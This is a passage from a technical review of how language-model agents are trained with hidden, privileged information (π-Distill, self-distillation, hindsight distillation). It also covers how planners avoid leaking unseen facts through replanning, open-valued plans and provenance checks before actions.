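where the average E is over episodes that the teacher produces. The teacher gains by earning rewards and loses by doing things the student would be unlikely to do. The number β sets the size of that penalty.

Suppose a user wants to cancel their most recent pending order, and the hidden information includes the order's number, 178. The student would open the list of orders half the time and otherwise guess among eight numbers, so it would name order 178 at once one time in sixteen. A teacher that always names the order immediately has a divergence from the student of ln 16, or 2.8 nats. A teacher that always opens the list first has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.7 nats. With β at 0.25, the penalty is about 0.7 points for naming the order immediately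 and 0.2 points for opening the list first. Both routes end in the same cancellation and the same reward, so the teacher scores higher by opening the list first.

The student's objective uses the same episodes:

J_student = E_{o∼T}[(S(o)/T(o)) R(o)] − β KL(T‖S).

The ratio S(o)/T(o) gives less weight to episodes that the student would seldom produce. The weighted average reward in the teacher's episodes then estimates what the student would earn by itself. This estimate is sound only if the teacher sometimes takes each action the student might take. If the teacher always opens the right search result, its episodes contain no failed guesses, so the estimate cannot account for the student's.

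The full objective is α J_teacher + (1 − α) J_student. Updates train only the teacher role at α = 1, only the student role at α = 0, and both equally at α = 0.5. At α = 1, the student still benefits because the two roles share weights. The developers varied β between 0 and 0.5, and a value above zero gave the best result in 17 of 21 configurations.

Robotics researchers had already tried adapting a teacher to its student. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2025), Messikommer and colleagues reduce the teacher's reward by an estimate of how much its actions differ from the student's. This encourages the teacher to choose routes that the student can follow with its own sensors. They tested the method on maze navigation, camera-guided drone flight and object manipulation.

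### What π-Distill achieved with agents

π-Distill was tested on τ-Bench and on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to plan trips within constraints. The hidden information for each training task came from the shortest successful run by DeepSeek V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters.

The table gives the success rates of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on tasks outside the training set. Training on τ-Bench used only the retail tasks, so the airline tasks test whether the skills transfer.

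| Training | TravelPlanner | τ-Bench retail | τ-Bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Fine-tuning on actions, then reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 23.5% | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill, α = 0 | 40.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% |
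| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% |
| π-Distill, α = 1 | 44.1% | 29.7% | 9.3% |

On TravelPlanner, π-Distill almost matched DeepSeek V3.1, which scored 45.0%. It also beat fine-tuning on DeepSeek's full reasoning, although it used only DeepSeek's actions. Its lead on τ-Bench retail was at most 2 points, about as large as the variation between repeated runs of the fine-tuning method. The airline scores come from 50 tasks and varied widely between runs. Each figure is an average over three runs, using each run's best three consecutive checkpoints.

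These results show that training with hidden information can improve a model's performance when that information is no longer available. The developers did not count how often the student stated facts it could not know, so the results don't establish that it was free of leaks.

The developers also compared three forms of hidden information. The first was the full sequence of tool calls, including arguments such as the name "Kevin Lau". The second kept the tool names but removed the arguments. The third was a hint that the model wrote for itself after reading the successful run. For each form, they measured the divergence between teacher and student before training and compared it with the final score.

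Final scores were generally lower when divergence was higher. With α at 0, tool names alone consistently gave the best results on τ-Bench, where they changed the model's behaviour least. A likely reason is that the sequence of tool calls is similar for many customers, whereas an argument may be an order number that the student still has to look up.

Low divergence sometimes accompanied poor performance. With α at 1 and only tool names in the prompt, the divergence on τ-Bench fell almost to zero early in training because the teacher had learned to ignore the hidden information, and the student ended up worse than with reinforcement learning alone. On TravelPlanner, some forms of hidden information initially made Qwen3-8B worse at the training tasks. Training only the student role generally worked poorly with these forms, whereas training the teacher role taught the model to use them. Training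 both roles equally avoided most of these failures.

The developers call this analysis observational because they did not vary the divergence while keeping everything else the same. The pattern did not hold in mathematics, where Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the initial divergence did not predict which kind of hidden information would work best for on-policy self-distillation (*What Should a Self-Teacher See?*).

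### On-policy self-distillation, step by step

π-Distill trains on episodes that the teacher writes. On-policy self-distillation uses the student's own writing, so the student gets feedback on the mistakes it actually makes. Robert and Qader describe the original version, which researchers developed for mathematics:

1. The student receives a problem and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. A copy of the same model receives the problem and its solution. It writes nothing, but at each position in the student's attempt it gives a probability for every possible next token.
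3. A program computes the forward divergence between the copy's probabilities and the student's at each position, limits the contribution of any single token, and averages the results.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this average. The copy's weights do not change.

Suppose the student has correctly written "x = 4" and is about to add "wait" and check its work. The copy has access to the right answer, 4, so it gives "wait" a low probability, and training makes the student less likely to check. If the student had written "x = 5", the copy might favour "wait" because 5 doesn't match the answer. The student can't distinguish these cases before it checks, so it learns some average of the two signals.

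The version for agents in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* combines this feedback with reward:

J = E_{o∼S}[R(o)] − β KL(S‖T).

The reward comes from episodes in which the student had no hidden information, so guessing receives only the reward it would receive in actual use. The second term, the reverse divergence, lowers the score when the student does something the informed teacher would not do.

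For this method, the amount of information in the prompt mattered more than the initial divergence. Full tool calls gave the best TravelPlanner results for both Qwen3 models and the best τ-Bench retail results for Qwen3-4B. But for Qwen3-8B on τ-Bench, they had the highest divergence and gave the worst results.

### Harms to reasoning models in mathematics

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that, in tests of five models that reason at length before answering, hidden information lowered accuracy on three mathematics competitions by up to 17%. This loss is relative, so a model that had solved 60% of the problems would fall to about 50%. The loss grew with the amount of information withheld from the student and was greatest when the models were allowed long answers.

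The trained models less often checked their work, returned to an earlier step or expressed doubt, even after adjusting for answer length. A larger teacher model produced the same pattern. It improved the students without hidden information, but those gains disappeared when hidden information was included.

A student's average accuracy can also rise while its solutions become less varied. Robert and Qader describe an experiment in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt success rate from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became slightly more reliable on problems it could often solve, but worse at finding unusual solutions to the others.

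It is less clear that the loss of words such as "wait" causes the drop in accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed or reduced the training pressure on these words in Qwen3-1.7B, the model used them about as often as before, and its accuracy did not improve. They found that the kind of attempt mattered more. In two model families, accuracy rose when students wrote short, direct answers during training, but fell when they wrote long reasoning with the same teacher and solutions. However, the long attempts also extended far beyond the part that received feedback, so length and reasoning style changed together.

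All these experiments used mathematics problems. For agents, Zou and colleagues found that detailed records helped a reasoning student on ALFWorld but harmed it on customer-service tasks. An agent that stops checking could act on an order number without reading the page, but the mathematics experiments didn't test this.

### Does the hidden answer contribute anything?

Several experiments suggest that much of the improvement in mathematics depends little on the hidden solution. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* trained Qwen3-8B with either correct solutions or solutions to other problems. The model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 59.5% with the correct solutions and to 67.6% with solutions to other problems. In another comparison, the teacher reasoned at length while the student answered directly. The student scored 59.4% with the correct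 solution and 60.3% with none.

*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that reducing the full forward divergence brought students closer to the informed teacher but made their answers shorter and less accurate. Qwen3-1.7B's average answer shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%.

The usual training method limits each token's contribution to the divergence. He et al. show that a very low limit can make training move the student away from the teacher instead of towards it. When the teacher gives a token a higher probability than the student does, the token's contribution exceeds the limit, so training no longer raises its probability. The remaining terms shift probability towards tokens to which the teacher gives a lower probability than the student does. As a result, the student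 tends to write longer answers with more checking. With this limit, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

The researchers then trained students to move away from the teacher. Qwen3-8B reached 73.3% with relevant solutions and 71.5% with solutions to other problems. When training continued too long, answers filled all the available space and accuracy collapsed. These figures come from 30 competition problems and one training run per setting, but the differences are large. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* used the same very low limit when comparing correct and wrong solutions, so the same effect may explain why the wrong ones worked so well.

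The hidden solution helps in some cases. Zhang and colleagues found that, at one stage of training, SmolLM3-3B scored 2 percentage points higher when its teacher had a full solution than when it had none. For Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the problem's own solution or list of key steps with one from another problem lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The base model could already solve many of these problems when it reasoned at length, so training may mainly have made an existing ability easier to use.

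An agent often lacks knowledge that reasoning can't supply, such as which menu contains a setting. In Zou and colleagues' ALFWorld test, replacing a successful record with one from another task nearly halved the student's score. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) cites a study by Zhu and colleagues that could reconcile the results. In that study, self-distillation worked when the hidden information was a rule shared by many inputs and failed when it was specific to one. For planners, this is the difference between how the environment generally works and facts that are specific to one episode.

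### Giving the teacher less to copy

If a complete solution biases the student towards one particular path, developers can give the teacher a more general hint instead. Tian and colleagues compared full solutions, which averaged 657 tokens, with hints averaging 18 to 39 tokens that named a strategy, described the kind of problem, or gave only its category. Compared with the full solution, the best hints raised the average score on three mathematics competitions by 1.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter student and 1.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter student. A 1.7-billion-parameter student did best with the full solution. The gains are small and are measured at the best checkpoint for each competition, but two of the three kinds of hint also did better than the full solution on average across three training runs with the larger students.

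Saadi and Wang keep the solution but hide random parts of it from the teacher. The teacher scores the student's attempt several times, each time with a different partial view, and the student learns from the average of these predictions. The earlier averaging result also applies here, with partial views in place of hidden facts. In tests on 500 mathematics problems, using several views made the teacher less sensitive to the choice between two correct solutions in 80.4% of cases.

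Averaging the teacher's targets over partial views of the hidden record can weaken a leak without removing it. Suppose the record identifies the right one of eight search results, and half of the partial views omit that fact. The teacher chooses the right result every time when it has the fact and one time in eight when it doesn't, so the average target gives the right result a probability of 56%. The leak falls from 3 bits to 0.8 bits, but the student's training data still contains no example of comparing the results.

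Other methods are meant to separate useful guidance from the hidden answer. Robert and Qader describe AR-OPD, which starts from a teacher that sees only the first half of a solution and moves 60% of the way towards one that sees all of it. They report that this reduced shortcuts in the students' answers by more than 20%. Another method shows the teacher the answer without the problem. Whatever the teacher can predict from the answer alone is probably a shortcut, so the method removes that part of the signal. Both results come from mathematics.

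### Choosing when to copy

A student should copy the teacher's click on a menu whose position it can learn, but not the teacher's choice among eight identical-looking files. ADVISOR, a method from Weihs and colleagues (2021), estimates during training where the student can learn to match the teacher. It trains an auxiliary copy of the student by imitation alone. The main student imitates the teacher where the auxiliary copy can match the teacher, and relies on reward elsewhere.

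At each history h, the main student's loss is

w(h) × imitation loss + [1 − w(h)] × reinforcement-learning loss,

with w(h) = exp(−kD). D is the KL divergence from the teacher to the auxiliary copy, and k sets how quickly the weight falls as they diverge. If the teacher is certain and the copy gives the teacher's action a probability p, the weight is simply p to the power k. With k = 4, an action that the copy predicts 95% of the time has an imitation weight of 0.81. For one of eight equally likely files, the weight is 0.0002, so reward determines almost everything.

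The auxiliary copy is necessary because the main student may differ from the teacher for a good reason. For example, it may have learned from reward to look first, which the teacher never does. Early in training, the copy also differs from the teacher on things it hasn't learned yet, so a low weight doesn't always indicate hidden information.

*The Next Screenshot Knows* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes gated hindsight distillation, a method for agents that operate phone apps. It uses recordings of successful runs and trains a student model to copy a teacher when the student fails. The student sees the current screen and the earlier steps. The teacher is the same model, but it also sees the next screenshot from the recording. For example, if the task is to turn on a text setting called Soft Wrap, several menus might contain it, and the next screenshot shows which one does.

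The student first writes its reasoning and an action. The teacher then predicts the most likely token at every position in that response, and a program reads an action from these predictions. The student learns from the teacher only if both of these conditions hold:

- the student's own action was wrong
- the teacher's predicted action matches the recorded one

The second condition filters out cases in which the teacher misinterprets the next screenshot. If no response in a batch meets both conditions, the student generates up to two more batches. Reinforcement learning continues throughout, with each action scored by how well it matches the recording.

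The table compares success rates on two sets of tasks in phone apps. Each result for reinforcement learning and gated distillation is an average over three runs.

| Model and training | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, fine-tuning | 46.6% | 29.7% |
| 7B model, reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 31.9% |
| 7B model, gated distillation | 52.7% | 43.1% |
| 8B model, fine-tuning | 59.1% | 39.1% |
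| 8B model, reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 37.4% |
| 8B model, gated distillation | 66.5% | 54.1% |

The next screenshot itself helped in separate tests. With the 7B model on AndroidWorld, the gate and the extra attempts raised success from 47.1% to 49.6% even when the teacher had no future information. Adding the next screenshot raised it to 52.7%. In a test with the 8B model, showing the teacher only the correct action gave 58.6%, slightly below the fine-tuned model's score. Showing it only the next screenshot gave 66.5%, so seeing the result of an action was evidently more useful than knowing the correct action.

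But the gate doesn't check whether the student could have known the answer. In the earlier example of eight files with similar names, the next screenshot would show the teacher that the third file was right, so the example would pass and the student would train on a guess. The gains suggest that most of the examples taught useful facts about apps, but Li and colleagues did not count how many involved facts specific to one run.

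Results in mathematics also suggest that failing a problem is not enough reason for a student to copy the teacher. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on problems the students could not yet solve. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the students moved closer to the teacher. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when training did not focus on failures. Unlike Li and colleagues' method, this procedure did not combine a check on the teacher's correction with reward from the student's own attempts.

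Another filter could select corrections that make sense without the hidden information. In mathematics, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) uses a judge model to label verified corrections as self-contained, dependent on the hidden source, or invalid. The judge is not told what kind of hidden information was used to produce each correction. Training then uses the shortest self-contained correction for each question. A similar judge could accept "look in the View menu" and reject "open the third file", but it would need information about which features of an app stay the same.

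*Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers* (Kim et al., 2025) presents a method in which the student, a robot, asks the teacher for a correction only when it needs one to get back on a path it can follow with its own observations. A related method uses reinforcement learning and chooses useful states from which to begin practice. Both are meant to focus training on situations from which the student can recover.

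Developers can also limit what the student can write. Koyluoglu trains a small advisor model to fill in a form for a separate agent that does the task. The training examples come from a teacher that has seen the agent's attempts and grades. Most fields have a fixed list of options, such as a general strategy or a common mistake to avoid. Details specific to one task, such as the size and colour of a shirt, come from the request. The form therefore has no place for a product that only a later search would reveal. On WebShop, the advisor raised the agent's success rate from 3.8% to 23.2% in a single evaluation of 500 requests.

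### Learning from reward without hidden inputs

Reinforcement learning can correct a habit of guessing because it rewards the outcome rather than agreement with a better-informed teacher. Suppose an agent guesses among eight search results in 90% of attempts and compares them in the other 10%. Guessing succeeds one time in eight, and comparing always succeeds. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the average reward is 0.21. Comparing earns 0.79 more than this average and guessing earns 0.09 less, so training makes comparison more common.

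As in testing, the environment must change between attempts, because otherwise the agent can earn full reward by memorizing the answer.

Reinforcement learning fails when the agent never looks before acting. After training on many leaked plans, an agent might compare the results only once in 10,000 attempts. If it attempts 1,000 tasks eight times each, there is a 45% chance that it never compares them, in which case its rewards provide no evidence that comparing would help. The student in the drawer example, whose teacher had never looked, had the same problem.

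Looking must also lead to a better action before reward can reinforce it. Suppose each look reduces the reward by 0.05 points, and the agent sometimes then guesses as if it had seen nothing. It has to use what it saw at least 6% of the time for looking to increase its average reward. Below that rate, training will discourage looking, even though the best policy is to look and then read the results carefully.

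The π-Distill experiments include a more general case of this failure. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0% on both TravelPlanner and τ-Bench and could not complete the tasks even with hidden information in its prompt. It had no successes to learn from, so direct reinforcement learning was not feasible. Fine-tuning the model on DeepSeek's full reasoning raised its TravelPlanner score to 6.4%, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it to 12.4%.

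A planner that tends to guess could similarly be prepared with a small set of clean plans in which the agent looks up information before using it. Another option is to begin practice partway through a task. Robert and Qader describe a method for mathematics that gives the student most of a solution to finish, then gradually gives it less. A web agent could start with the list of orders already open and learn to choose the right one. Once it can do that, training could start one page earlier, where opening the list takes the agent to a situation it already knows how to handle.

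## What should a deployed planner do about things it has not yet seen?

A planner that has learned not to guess still has to write something in place of a missing fact. It can write a provisional plan and revise it when the fact appears on the screen, or write a plan that works whatever the fact turns out to be. A separate check can stop the agent from acting on any detail that has no source.

### Replanning after every action

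In Erdogan and colleagues' system, the planner writes a new plan after each of the executor's actions, using the user's request, the current page, the past actions and its own past plans. It removes steps that no longer apply, corrects mistaken assumptions and adds details from the new page. The first plan can therefore include "review the results", and a later plan can name the item to open.

The plan also serves as the agent's memory, because the planner's input leaves out the full text of earlier pages. In the task about monthly order counts, the report was too long for one screen. The first revised plan recorded the counts for January to April, the next added May to October, and the last added November and December. In Erdogan and colleagues' printed example, the last plan gives 11 orders for November, but the agent's final answer gives 5. At least one must be wrong, so even a fact the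 planner read from a page can change before it reaches the user.

### The search for a library at CMU

In one map task, a user asks how long it takes to walk from the Carnegie Museum of Art to "a library at CMU". The planner starts from the front page of OpenStreetMap and writes seven steps: search for libraries at CMU, select one, open the directions tool, enter the museum, enter the selected library, choose walking, and read the time. The plan doesn't name a library because the planner hasn't seen one yet. Erdogan and colleagues report that the planner failed this task earlier, when it asked for directions before finding a particular library.

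The executor searches for "Library at CMU", and the page shows "No results found". The planner then writes four new steps: search for libraries near CMU, look through the results, get walking directions from the museum to each one, and report the closest. The executor searches for "Library near CMU", and the printed example ends there.

The first plan had no step for an empty list, so replanning gave the agent a way to continue. The new wording isn't a leak, because the planner had seen the search fail. But the user wanted a library at the university, and the agent is now looking for the one closest to the museum. Pittsburgh's main public library shares a building complex with the museum, so the agent could report a very short walk to a library that doesn't belong to the university. The agent could instead have searched for "Carnegie Mellon University library", which would have kept the user's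 request unchanged.

### What the gain from replanning measures

With the strongest executor, replanning raised success on WebArena-Lite from 72 to 89 of the 165 tasks (43.63% to 53.94%). It raised success from 70 to 80 tasks with the executor trained only on benchmark data, and from 49 to 73 with the untrained executor.

Several things changed at once, so these gains don't measure the benefit of reducing leakage. The planner could read each new page, which might explain the whole improvement. It had also trained on additional replanning examples, whose annotator worked under the rule against describing later search results. To save computation, Erdogan and colleagues also switched the training method to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

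Running the retrained planner only once, at the start of each task, would show how much the extra training contributed. Isolating the effect of the annotation rule would require a paired test like the one suggested earlier for opening plans. The developers report neither test.

### Plans that leave a fact open

Replanning requires another call to the planner whenever a new fact appears. A plan can avoid some of these calls if it allows for missing facts.

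A planner can write conditional steps. For the library task, it could write, "Search for 'library at CMU'. If nothing appears, search for 'Carnegie Mellon University library'." Erdogan and colleagues' planner may write such steps, although its instructions discourage complicated ones. The planner has to anticipate each outcome, and the number of routes grows quickly, with three yes-or-no questions producing up to eight.

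Named blanks leave the value open instead. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, have a planner write every step in advance and give each result a label. The library plan could look like this:

1. #E1 = search the map for libraries at CMU
2. #E2 = choose one library from #E1
3. #E3 = find the walking time from the Carnegie Museum of Art to #E2

Tools and other models carry out the steps and fill in the labels, and a final model writes the answer. On average over six sets of questions, this method used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct, in which the model reasons again after every tool result, and its accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher. Most of the saving comes from not resending the instructions, examples and growing history to the model at every step.

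This format also keeps tool results out of the training plans. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter planner on about 2,000 plans that GPT-3.5 had written before any tool ran. The plans could still have included facts GPT-3.5 remembered, and lucky guesses could have remained in the training data because the developers kept only plans that led to correct answers.

The blanks leave the values open, but the sequence of steps is fixed. If #E1 is "No results found", there is no library to choose for #E2. *PreAct* (2024) similarly notes that this kind of planning struggles with complex tasks that require observations along the way.

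Stricter formats make it harder for a planner to guess a value it has not yet seen. One design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) stores tool results under names, and the model can refer only to names that already exist. A developer could also require every order number to be a stored result, so that the model could not type an invented one. *PROVISO* (2026) instead prompts the model to list the functions it needs and write "null" for any value that a tool must supply. If a user asked for walking directions from a museum to a place that a tool must find, the model would enter the museum as the starting point and null as the destination.

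A plan can also include explicit steps to gather information, such as "find out which libraries belong to CMU". *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) combines these steps with named blanks in an agent that gathers evidence from documents before identifying a user's main problem.

A program can check that these steps come early enough. In the planning problems of *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025), an action can run only when its inputs are known, and its outputs then become known. The library task starts with the museum and the university's name. "Get directions" also needs a destination, so it can't come first. "Find a library" needs only the university's name, and it outputs the destination. A plan that passes the check includes a step to find the destination, but that step may still find nothing.

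### Listing what the planner receives

To check whether a detail has a source, a developer needs an exact list of the planner's inputs at the moment of decision. *MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives such a list for a planner that controls teams of agents in simulated tasks. The planner is not a language model, but it also replans after every action. It receives a target score and the agents' observations up to the present. The simulator's hidden state, which the paper writes with a separate symbol, is not an input.

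The list should also record where each input comes from. For example, someone sets the target score in deployment, but in training it was the score that the recorded agents went on to achieve, which is information from the future. Paster and colleagues' example of the lucky gamble shows how this can mislead a model.

A program that checks the plans from Erdogan and colleagues' replanner should accept an order number only if it appears in the request or in a page the planner has received. The replanner also receives its past plans, but if those counted as sources, a number the planner invented in one step would pass the check in the next. The checking program therefore has to store the earlier pages, even though the planner no longer receives them.

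### Checking details before the agent acts

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a check of this kind called ProvenanceGuard. It runs before actions that change something, such as sending money or editing a file, and uses a language model to answer three questions:

1. Is the tool suitable for the current step of the plan?
2. Does each value follow from the request or from the output of an earlier tool?
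3. Does the available information leave only one reasonable action?

A value doesn't have to appear word for word. For example, a payment of $1,700 is acceptable if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. Text the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt. The model answers the last question without seeing the proposed action, so it can't simply justify that action.

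If any answer is no, ProvenanceGuard blocks the action. An invented order number should fail even if it is in the plan, because the plan doesn't count as evidence. The agent could then look up the real one. It would need to ask the user only about things it can't find on any page, such as which of two suitable products they prefer.

She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt that asked a model to judge each action, using 11 models for both methods. On requests that mostly lacked necessary information, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of faulty runs, compared with 44.3% for the single prompt. On WorkBench, a benchmark with a wider mix of errors, it missed 18.7%, compared with 32.4%. It also interrupted 13.0% of successful WorkBench runs, compared with 31.2% for the single prompt. On 34 runs with no faulty actions, ProvenanceGuard raised more false alarms (14.5% against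 10.9%), but the runs were too few to tell whether the difference was real.

The WorkBench result is the better guide to invented details, and it varied greatly with the model that ran the checks. ProvenanceGuard missed 0.3% of the faulty runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 51.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The tests also had a hindsight problem, because the recorded runs contained no plans and GPT-5 reconstructed each step of the plan after seeing the action. A step written to fit an action may make the choice of tool look more reasonable than the agent's real plan would have.

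*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) traces the facts needed to derive each value because, as with source checks on datasets, a matching value in the history is not enough. For example, to justify order 178 as the most recent pending order, the check must establish that it is pending and that no newer order is pending. The source must also be one the agent may rely on, a requirement that *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) includes in its survey of such methods. An address in a stranger's product review, for instance, shouldn't determine where a parcel goes.

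### When to write a new plan

Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that replanning after every action can be slow. Their agent took about 11 steps per task, so the planner ran about 11 times instead of once. Each call can also take longer than the last because the history keeps growing. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) proposes a controller that decides at each step whether to replan and limits the tokens and time for each call.

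Frequent replanning can also make an agent less successful. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, express the trade-off as a rule. An agent should replan only when

V(new plan) − V(current plan) > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

V is the expected future reward under each plan. The terms on the right are penalties for the text of the new plan, the delay, and the instability from changing course too often. Paglieri and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model on a survival game and a search through a partly hidden network. The model did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the network task, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most.

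Telling models to "plan only when necessary" was unreliable, because they often planned either every time or never. Training worked better when Paglieri and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on examples with plans at varied intervals, then used reinforcement learning. The model scored slightly higher in the survival game than the untrained 70-billion-parameter model (0.387 to 0.379) and produced 85% fewer tokens.

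The best interval between plan updates depends on the task and the training. In *PilotRL* (2025), an agent in the simulated world BabyAI did best when it updated its plan at every step, and its success rate fell by 14.96% when it updated every five steps. The agent had trained with updates at every step, so it may have done worse with longer intervals partly because they were unfamiliar.

Another option is to replan only after a surprise. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tests an agent that works with a partner and replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts the agent's expectations. In one setting, it replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533. An agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and earned 1,490.

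It is still unclear how much it matters when a planner replans. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) examined nine works on replanning and on evaluating the models used for it, and found none that compared against replanning at random times. Without that comparison, a good result may come from how many times the planner replans rather than when it does so.

For web tasks, a planner could use the open steps in a plan to decide when to revise it. The agent in the order-count task took nine actions, so replanning between them produces eight revised plans. Only three add new counts, and the other five come while the executor is still opening the report and filling in its settings. The planner could instead run when the executor reaches a step such as "analyse the results", when more results appear, or when a search fails. Erdogan and colleagues suggest that the executor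 could decide when to replan, but they did not test this.

### Plans that are too vague

A plan such as "find the answer and report it" leaks no hindsight, but it leaves the executor to do the planning. Erdogan and colleagues found that an executor given only an initial plan was good at definite tasks, such as opening a page or sorting a table, but struggled to analyse content that appeared along the way. The untrained executor gained the most from replanning, perhaps because it was the least able to work out vague steps.

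The opening plan for the order-count task is better balanced. It names the Orders report, the start and end dates, the monthly setting and the "Show Report" button, and leaves only the counts unspecified.
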